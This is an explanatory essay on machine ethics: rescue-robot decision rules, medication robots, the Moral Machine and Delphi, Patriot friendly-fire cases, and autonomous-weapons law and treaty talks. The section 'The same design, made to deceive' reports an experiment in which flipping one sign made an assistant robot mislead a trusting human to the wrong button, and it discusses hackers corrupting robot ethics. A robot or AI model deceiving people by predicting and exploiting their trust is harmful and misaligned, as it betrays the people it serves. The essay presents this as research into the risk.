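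One change of direction can be enough to lose both H and H2. Suppose that they are on opposite sides of A, that A needs 4 seconds to reach either, and that both will fall in after 6 seconds. If A drives towards H for 1.5 seconds and then turns round, it needs another 1.5 seconds to get back to where it started and 4 more to reach H2. It arrives after 7 seconds, one second after both have fallen in.

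Recomputing the choice also had a benefit. H didn't drive in a perfectly straight line, and fresh simulations corrected A's prediction as it approached. A better repair would keep the simulations but add a commitment rule, under which A changes its target only if

score of new target > score of current target + m

where m is a margin that the designers choose. If the scores hover around 5 and m is 1, A continues towards H. Once H has turned away from the hole, the pull towards it disappears and A is free to go to H2.

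How firmly an agent should commit to a plan depends on how fast the world changes. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared simulated agents that seldom reconsidered their plans with agents that reconsidered often. Broadly, the committed agents did better in slowly changing worlds and the others in quickly changing ones. A commitment rule also can't guarantee that an agent makes its first choice in time. According to *Buridan's Principle* (2016), no device can always make a discrete decision from continuously varying input within a fixed time. The principle is named after an imaginary ass that starves because it can't choose between two bales of hay. In practice, engineers can make very long delays extremely rare, so this limit matters much less for A than its lack of memory.

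### Whether commitment replaces a principle

A commitment rule would probably have prevented most of the 14 double failures, but it wouldn't determine whom A should save. Winfield and colleagues left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought the choice should be made on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

If two people have equal claims to rescue, picking one at random and sticking to the choice is defensible. One reader of Winfield's post quoted an Isaac Asimov novel in which robots do this. Picking whichever person the sensors detect first is less fair, because a camera may systematically take longer to detect people in dark clothes. If the claims are unequal, for example because three people are on one side and one on the other, sticking to the choice keeps the robot going towards a target it may have chosen for no good reason.

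An arbitrary choice in a program can determine which human a robot protects, even if nobody intended it to. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt, on a simulated five-by-five grid, an experiment in which a robot tries to keep two humans from falling into a hole. They used a model checker, a program that examines every possible course of events, to prove that a human never fell in if the robot believed that human was in danger and believed it had a clear path to them. But the hole was often in the way. The first human never fell in, while the second sometimes did, because the robot's opening move always took it to the same far corner. Several squares were equally close to its goal, and the program happened to pick that one.

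The proof also depends on the designers' order of priority among humans and robots and their severity score for each outcome. It can show that the program follows these, but not that they are right. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, later built a robot whose ethical rules people can read and whose decisions are logged for inspection. They used Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as an example, but acknowledged that those laws don't determine whom to save when the robot can save only one of two people.

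### The same design, made to deceive

A robot that can predict what helps a person can also predict what harms them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) showed this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two humanoid robots, an assistant and a stand-in for a human. The stand-in had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The assistant knew, and could walk to either button, point to either one or do nothing.

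For each action, the assistant predicted where both would end up and gave each of them a desirability score, which rose with the distance from the wrong button. A single line of code then combined the two scores. The preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), gives the three versions:

helpful: q = q_human

competitive: q = q_robot

aggressive: q = −q_human

The assistant took the action with the highest q. In the helpful version, it pointed to the correct button when the human headed for the wrong one. In the competitive version, it went to the correct button itself, sometimes blocking the human's way. With a minus sign in front of the human's score, it waited until the human headed for the correct button and then pointed to the wrong one. The human changed direction and lost, because the researchers had programmed it to trust the assistant.

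Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the risk of someone corrupting a robot's ethics raises serious doubts about building ethics into safety-critical robots. They consider dishonest manufacturers and badly chosen user settings, but worry most about hackers. They think explicitly ethical robots are uniquely vulnerable because a few rules control their behaviour.

The experiment supports part of this by showing that the change is trivial for someone who can edit the code, but it doesn't test how hard it is to get that access. Robots without ethical programming can have the same weakness. For example, a self-driving car's planner may penalize collision risk, and reversing the sign of that penalty could also turn the car into a weapon. The worry about deception is better supported, because the assistant could mislead the human only by predicting how the human would respond to its advice.

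### When a patient refuses medicine

Winfield's robot used the top-down approach, in which designers write the ethical rules in advance. In the bottom-up approach, software learns from examples of acceptable behaviour or from people's judgements. In *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argued that a capable machine would need to combine the two.

Judging actions by their consequences suits the top-down approach because a robot can estimate those consequences by simulation. In the Robohub article *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield considers it much harder to build a robot around duties or virtues. But Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a small humanoid robot with duties. It reminds patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the robot can accept this, remind them again later or notify a doctor. It has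 to balance preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's right to decide for themselves.

A doctor enters how much harm missing the dose could do and how many hours that harm would take to occur, and enters the same information for the lost benefit. The Andersons' software derived a general principle for balancing the duties from particular cases on which ethicists agreed.

A simplified calculation shows what the robot then does. Suppose the harm from a missed dose grows steadily:

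harm after t hours = H × t / T

where H is the greatest possible harm and T is the time it takes to develop. For a heart drug with an H of 2 and a T of 4 hours, the harm reaches 1 after 2 hours. If that is the level at which preventing harm outweighs autonomy, the robot notifies the doctor then. For a vitamin with an H of 0.5, it never does. Someone who gave autonomy more weight might set the level at 1.5, and the patient would have another hour before the robot called the doctor. The medical facts are the same in both cases.

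| Approach | Facts it needs about the refusal | Where its values come from |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in advance | Whether the patient understands the choice, and how dangerous a missed dose is | Designers rank health and free choice |
| Learning from verdicts | A description of the scene that includes whatever influenced the people who judged similar scenes | The verdicts, along with any prejudice in them |
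| The Andersons' hybrid | The size and timing of harms and benefits, which a doctor supplies | Designers choose the duties, and ethicists' verdicts set the balance |

The hybrid works partly because its task is narrow. It has only three actions, the most drastic of which is to call a doctor, and it doesn't have to work out why the patient refused. A patient may refuse because the pill causes nausea, because they have already taken it, or because they are confused and think the robot is trying to poison them, and a good nurse would respond differently in each case.

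### Forty million answers about crashes

The Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars, is the best-known attempt to collect people's moral judgments about how machines should act. Participants saw a car that could no longer avoid killing someone and chose who should die. The scenes varied features such as the number of people, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally. Edmond Awad and colleagues gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories and published the results in *Nature* in 2018.

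Worldwide, participants preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three broad groups, labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern group, which included many Asian countries, and stronger in the Southern group, which included much of Latin America. People from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

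The participants volunteered, and many were young, male and university-educated, so the averages don't represent whole populations. The survey also made people choose between the two sides. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people say that a car should treat both sides equally, most did so for features such as age and sex. The forced choice may therefore explain much of the apparent wish to favour the young. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already rejected any distinction by age or sex in such crashes.

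Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues nevertheless turned the answers into a decision procedure. They used data from 1.3 million participants to model each person's preferences, then combined the models' predictions in a vote to decide new dilemmas. Voting produces a decision when people disagree, but it doesn't show that the majority is right, and the result depends on whose votes are counted.

The survey's scenes also gave participants facts that a car rarely has, such as how old everyone was and who would die. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software never labelled the woman a pedestrian, and earlier braking would have helped her more than any ranking of whose life to save.

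### Delphi

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) addressed everyday situations instead of rare dilemmas. They trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdworkers' judgements of short descriptions of behaviour. Delphi answered 92.8% of new examples from the same collection correctly, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, an unmodified general language model. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the gap doesn't apply to current models.

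Delphi could take some context into account. It judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing a bear to save a child acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It handled exceptions to the law less well. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports the researchers' view that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, while many people would overlook running one in an emergency.

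The 92.8% figure measures agreement with the judgements in the collection, so about one answer in 14 is wrong by that standard. The judgements themselves may also be wrong. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects to the training data, some of which came from online forums, and to the claim that the data represent diverse views. Its main objection is that Delphi is an inconsistent model of normative ethics, the study of what people ought to do. Jiang and colleagues call the model descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people think. But when someone asks whether an action is acceptable, the output "it's wrong" is a judgement about what they should do.

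This objection is convincing for a robot, which would act on the answer, but weaker against Delphi as a research tool. Jiang and colleagues report pervasive biases and inconsistencies, and don't propose that machines should simply follow majority opinion. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people should revise their principles in light of considered judgements, but also reject common judgements that conflict with justice. For machines, that again means a hybrid approach. Other researchers have since used Delphi to steer software agents in text-based games towards social norms and to help detect unsafe dialogue. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published a revised account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

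Delphi judges the ethics of actions that a person has described in writing. A care robot would have to write the description itself, and "giving a patient her medicine" and "giving a patient medicine she has refused" can describe the same movement. Details missing from the description can't affect the judgment. The robot constitutions that Google DeepMind derived from a language model have the same limit, because their rules can apply only to what is in the model's description of the scene.

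### Why moral terms are hard to program

People who agree on every fact may still disagree on principles. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) describes planning software in which every action and every fact has a number, negative if it is morally bad and positive if it is good. If a carer plans to hide a pill in a patient's food, for example, the deception might get −3 and the patient's better health +5. A principle that adds up the numbers permits the plan, because the total is +2, but one that forbids any morally bad action does not. More data about the patient wouldn't settle which principle to use, and someone would also have to justify the numbers.

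Even when people agree on a principle, they still have to define its terms. Everyone may accept that a robot shouldn't give medicine without consent, but no sensor measures consent. A microphone can record the word "yes", but consent also requires that the patient understand what the medicine does, be able to weigh the decision and be free from pressure. A patient with dementia may say "yes" to everything, while another patient may say "no" only because of the taste and gladly take the same drug as a tablet.

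Harm was simple to define in Winfield's arena, where it was a position inside a square, but for a patient it can include pain, a fall next week, or the distress of being treated like a child. Dignity is even harder to define, because the same robot arm movements that help someone undress can be respectful behind a closed door and humiliating in front of visitors. Engineers can measure substitutes such as contact force or whether the door is closed, but the robot will then protect those substitutes even when they differ from what people care about. Training a classifier on people's labels doesn't remove the difficulty, because people will disagree about which scenes are undignified.

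Exceptions cause trouble even with an agreed principle and workable definitions. A care robot should usually follow the rule "Don't pass on what a patient tells you in private", but not when a patient says they have taken a whole bottle of pills. Designers can add that exception, but then they need another for a patient who is obviously joking. This is the qualification problem again, made harder because people may notice a missing exception only after the robot has harmed someone.

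These obstacles need different responses. A hospital or legislature can settle a disputed principle for practical purposes by choosing a policy. Narrowing a robot's task makes its terms easier to define, as the medication robot shows. For unforeseen exceptions, the robot needs a cautious default and a person to call, though calling helps only if that person answers in time.

### Acting without settled principles

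People also act without settled principles. A nurse can respond kindly and sensibly to a patient's refusal without having chosen between moral theories, and philosophers who disagree about the theories often agree about the case. It seems unfair to require a complete theory from robots if society doesn't require one from nurses. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) similarly treats the choice of rules as an open problem and uses Asimov's laws only to test its design.

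This is a good reply to anyone who wants to keep robots out of hospitals until philosophers agree on ethics, but nurses rely on more than intuition. They have training, professional codes and consent laws, and they can ask the patient unplanned questions. They can also explain their decisions afterwards, and can lose their licence over an indefensible one. A robot can keep a log, but the people who built and deployed it remain responsible.

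Care robots running the same software would share any fault in it, as Waymo's cars do, whereas a nurse who gives too little weight to refusals affects only that nurse's patients. The manufacturer could correct all the robots, but only after someone had recognised the fault. Moral errors are harder to recognise than collisions, because a patient who has been gently pressured into taking a pill may look like a success in the robot's records.

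## Weapons that must tell whom they may attack

*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Most of those that have long been in use defend ships, bases and troops against incoming missiles. One is Patriot, a US Army system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them in software and fires missiles at them, with or without a crew's approval depending on its mode. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking them for enemy missiles, killing three airmen.

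### The Tornado

On 22 March the Tornado had just begun to descend towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet (5,500 metres). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. The Patriot crew's radar screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming straight at them.

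The software applied that label to an object if its flight fitted certain criteria and it did not answer an electronic query called identification friend or foe (IFF). The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet coming down to land met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

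The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground staff had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Loading them would have helped only if the fault had left Mode 1 working. The classification rule treated the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of an enemy, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also fails to reply.

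The inquiry says the battery was operating autonomously, meaning without a direct link to its headquarters. The crew launched the missile themselves. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft. They had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. MIT Technology Review describes a control station that displays the computers' conclusions as icons, and an icon alone doesn't show how soon the label might change.

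US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure and found no negligence. The crew obeyed the rules, but the rules did not protect a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British findings explain more than the American ones because they also cover the criteria, the rules of engagement, the training and the flight routes.

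### The F/A-18

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* that commanders tried to add a check after the loss of the Tornado. They put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a missile launched, but they kept the system in automatic mode.

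On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready. As the interceptor approached the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its own seeker and detected the F/A-18.

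The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command, whose summary says that two batteries and the command post all mistook the jet for a missile, and that the command post ordered two launches. Hawley's account can explain the order, since "ready" amounted to "fire", but the two accounts disagree on whether the original track came from the jet. The summary doesn't explain how the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley offers a mechanism, but outsiders can't check it because the full Army reports are classified.

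The summary also says that each report of a missile increased confidence in the others. But similar radars running the same software may well make the same error, so their agreement is weak evidence.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually announced that nobody would be disciplined.

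### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

US Patriot units fired at nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during the invasion, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), so 18% of the 11 targets were friendly. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, which means Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on roughly one flight in 20,000. These errors were very rare per flight but made up a large share of the engagements because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

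That ratio comes from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. It rated Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success, but found that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft, and that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. If one flight in 1,000 had a silent transponder, there would be 41 silent friendly aircraft and nine ballistic missiles, so judging from silence alone, an object that didn't answer would more likely be friendly.

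Hawley reported in 2007 that operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying objects, but that developers had not fully corrected this and trainers had not told the crews. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that their skill at following other air traffic had "atrophied". The Army's board called the system "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

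The first fix, putting launchers on standby, failed within days. After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without Air Force approval, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft but left too little time to stop many ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control and a working IFF system, and the RAF adopted an IFF check after take-off. By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had added oversight and taught crews to question the software's labels. But training was not much longer, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not go as scripted.

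More human control may not be enough, because operators are prone to automation complacency. An Army general described the operators' job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley also accepts that a crew that had to approve every shot could not cope with a mass missile attack.

The same kind of error happened with another system in December 2024. After months of Houthi missile attacks, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a US F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile and shot it down, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy's investigators cited, among other things, a lack of joint training between the cruiser and its carrier group, as The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports.

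### What the law requires

Patriot's software only had to tell aircraft from missiles. A weapon used near people has to comply with international humanitarian law, which limits how armies fight. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions states the main rules. The US has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

| Rule | What a sensor can measure | What needs judgement |
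|---|---|---|
| Distinction: attack only military objectives, combatants, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting | Shape, heat, movement, radio and radar signals, an object that looks like a rifle | Whether an armed person is a fighter, a guard or a farmer, and whether they are still taking part |
| Proportionality: don't attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage | How many people are nearby and how far the blast will reach | What the attack would gain, and how much harm is too much for that gain |
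| Precautions: do everything feasible to verify the target, limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Whether the view is clear and whether anyone has entered the area | Which further checks are feasible, and how much doubt should stop the attack |
| Protection of people out of the fight: don't attack those who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight | Raised hands, a white flag, a body that doesn't move | Whether a person means to surrender, and whether someone lying still is wounded or hiding |

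Some targets require little judgement. An air-defence radar gives off a characteristic signal and has no civilian use, so a weapon that homes in on the signal will usually hit something military. Identifying people is harder because their status depends on what they are doing and why. A civilian who carries ammunition to a firing position may temporarily lose protection from attack. The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

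Proportionality can't be reduced to a measurement. A program may estimate that a strike will kill three bystanders, but the law doesn't specify how much military gain would justify those deaths. The gain also depends on the rest of the battle, since destroying a bridge may stop an advance in the morning but achieve nothing by the evening.

### Ten fighters among a thousand people

Suppose that a town has 1,000 people in the streets, 10 of whom are fighters. A classifier recognises 99% of fighters (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of civilians (its specificity). It flags

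fighters: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

civilians: 990 × 0.01 = 9.9

Half the people it flags are civilians, even though it is right about 99% of the people in each group. The same calculation in odds shows where the problem lies:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 10/990 × 0.99/0.01 = 1

The flag multiplies the odds by 99, but they start at 1 to 99.

Calibration matters here because engineers may have tested the classifier on equal numbers of fighters and civilians. In that test, 99% of the people it flagged were fighters, so a stated confidence of 0.99 was correct. In the town, the same flag is right only half the time, even if every image is as clear as in the test. If the engineers know the true proportion of fighters, they can correct the confidence to 0.50, and a weapon that requires 0.95 will not fire at anyone flagged. This correction protects civilians but doesn't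 help the weapon find fighters, and it relies on someone's estimate of the proportion of fighters. If a commander enters 10% instead of 1%, the corrected confidence is 0.92, although half the people flagged are still civilians.

Context can change the result in either direction. If half of the 1,000 people are fighters, the classifier flags 495 fighters and 5 civilians. In the town, a second clue that is 50 times as common among fighters, such as having just fired at soldiers, would raise the odds that a flagged person is a fighter from even to 50 to 1, a probability of 98%. But if both clues depend on the same long object, which might be a shovel, the second adds almost nothing. If a wedding party carries rifles and the specificity drops to 90%, the classifier flags 99 civilians along with its 9.9 fighters, so only 9% of the people it flags are fighters.

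A person correctly flagged as a fighter may still not be a lawful target. If two of the ten fighters have surrendered and the classifier still flags them as fighters, only 40% of the people it flags are lawful targets.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed a program that would hold a weapon to the law. His ethical governor, which he developed with US Army funding and described in a 2009 book, sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. It is a top-down design and, simplified, permits an attack only if

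no prohibition applies ∧ at least one obligation applies

The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the obligations from the mission's rules of engagement. If an attack passes, the governor looks for a weapon and an aiming point that keep the expected civilian damage below a ceiling, which is higher for more important targets. Setting the ceiling is a value judgement that people have to make. Suppose a large bomb would cause 5 units of damage and a small missile 1. The governor would choose the missile if the ceiling were 2 units and hold fire if it were 0.5.

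In one of Arkin's simulations, a drone found a group of fighters in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because of the location. The simulation shows that the rules work on correct inputs, but not that a real sensor could supply those inputs.

A governor of this kind would probably have approved the launch against the Tornado. It would have received the report of an incoming anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the battery to defend itself. No prohibition would have applied, because the system had not identified the Tornado as friendly.

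Arkin claimed only that machines could eventually behave better than soldiers, not that they would be perfect. A robot doesn't act out of fear, anger or revenge, and it can hold fire at the risk of its own destruction. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants.

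People also attack the wrong targets by mistake. In 1994, two US F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people, after the pilots flew past the helicopters and misidentified them by eye. GAO (1997), the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the investigation. US Central Command (CENTCOM) later acknowledged that in 2023 US forces had struck a Syrian civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto, after mistaking him for an al-Qaeda target.

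These cases support Arkin's low opinion of human performance, but they don't show whether a machine would do better. The Tornado case gives him some support, because an uncrewed battery would have risked only equipment and so might have waited longer, which would probably have saved the aircraft. But the battery was also protecting ground troops, so waiting had other risks. No public trial has compared an autonomous weapon with soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, so the claim that a machine would do better remains a hypothesis.

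### Sharkey's and Asaro's objections

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, argued that no program could yet apply the principle of distinction. The law defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer no list of features to look for. Soldiers use common sense to work out what people intend, for example that a crowd with rifles has gathered to bury someone. He also held that no sensor or formula could decide whether an attack was proportionate.

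Part of Sharkey's objection depends on the technology of its time. Image networks recognise rifles and uniforms far better than they did when he began writing about this in the 2000s, and language models can describe the likely purpose of a gathering. But recognising a rifle was never the hardest part, and the leading models that Jindal and colleagues tested in 2025 were much less reliable at judging danger from video than from text. Sharkey's point about proportionality doesn't depend on the technology, because better sensors can't supply a missing value.

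In a 2012 article, the philosopher Peter Asaro compared killing in war with a court's judgement. He argued that no one should be killed unless a human being has considered whether the killing is justified, and that a machine matching someone to a target profile doesn't consider anything. On this view, using an autonomous weapon to kill would be wrong even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

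No measurement can refute Asaro's argument, but other practices raise doubts about it. Soldiers who fire artillery at a map reference don't consider each person they kill, and most lawyers accept that as lawful. Asaro can reply that a human still judges the particular attack, whereas someone who writes a target profile months earlier knows neither the place nor the people. His argument is strongest against weapons aimed at people and barely applies to missile defence. Keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee consideration either, as the crew's one minute in the Tornado case shows.

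### Whether existing law is enough

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, replied to the critics in 2013 that autonomy alone doesn't make a weapon unlawful. The law forbids weapons that no one can aim at a military objective or whose effects no one can limit. A weapon that can't recognise civilians may still be lawful in a desert or on the high seas, where there are none. Armies could program the level of doubt at which a weapon must hold fire, and the commanders who deploy it would be responsible for its use. If an autonomous weapon spared more civilians than the alternatives, the duty to take precautions might require its use.

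The calculation for the town supports Schmitt's view that lawfulness depends heavily on where and how an army uses a classifier. The same classifier is useless where 1% of people are fighters and fairly reliable where half are. His reliance on commanders is less convincing. Central Command found that the Tornado's crew had followed the rules, and it judged the strike on Masto lawful although it killed the wrong man. The legal test is whether a decision was reasonable given what people knew, so a lawful decision can still kill the wrong person. When software supplies most of what a commander knows, and the commander can't inspect how it reached a label, it is harder to say whose decision was unreasonable.

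Partly for this reason, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded and surrendering fighters. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus is a military objective only while it carries soldiers, and an autonomous weapon might strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

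These limits would remove many of the hardest judgements in the table, but they wouldn't prevent errors of perception. Anti-radiation missiles are military by nature, but Patriot still hit a Tornado aircraft that it had mistaken for one. The ICRC's ban would also rule out a weapon that told fighters from civilians better than the artillery it replaced. Schmitt's side can fairly object to that loss, if anyone builds such a weapon. The ICRC also supports the ban because weapons made to recognise and kill people could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

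### The talks in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts certain arms. On 4 September 2026, after three years of meetings, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a future agreement. According to the group's chair, quoted in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the elements include a description of the weapons, requirements for human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were missing. Russia said that existing law was sufficient and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

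The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had rejected "negotiate", and the final text used "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

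The result is weaker than what the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had asked for in a joint appeal in August (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*), but it still leaves a binding protocol possible. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution that called for negotiations. Those states could write a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the US and Russia never joined that treaty and might not join this one.

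US policy also does not require a person to approve each attack. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, a description that fits much of Patriot's work.

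ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the Geneva draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Such wording can mean little in practice. Hawley writes that Patriot operated for some 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined and which officials considered met if there was "a warm body" at the controls. A useful rule would have to specify what the person must know, how much time they must have and what they can stop.

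### What is known about recent use

Navies and armies have openly used automatic defences against missiles for decades. Evidence for the use of weapons that pick out people or vehicles by themselves is much weaker. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely.

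The most cited case is from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces there had pursued retreating fighters in 2020 with weapons including the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone. It said the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that a drone had chosen a target on its own or that anyone had died in such an attack. The manufacturer said an operator has to select the target.

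In Ukraine, some drones steer themselves over the last few hundred metres after an operator has chosen the target, so jamming the radio link no longer stops them. Developers have also described drones that search for targets themselves, but outsiders have seldom been able to confirm how these performed in combat.

Software can also influence people's decisions about whom to attack. In 2024 +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine said officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases and sometimes spent only about 20 seconds checking a target. The Israeli military denied that it used a system to identify militants, described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts verified each target independently.

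Outsiders can rarely settle such disputes. The same drone may fly with or without an operator choosing the target, and the wreckage may not show which. The decisive evidence is usually in a software log, which the army that launched the drone has little reason to publish.
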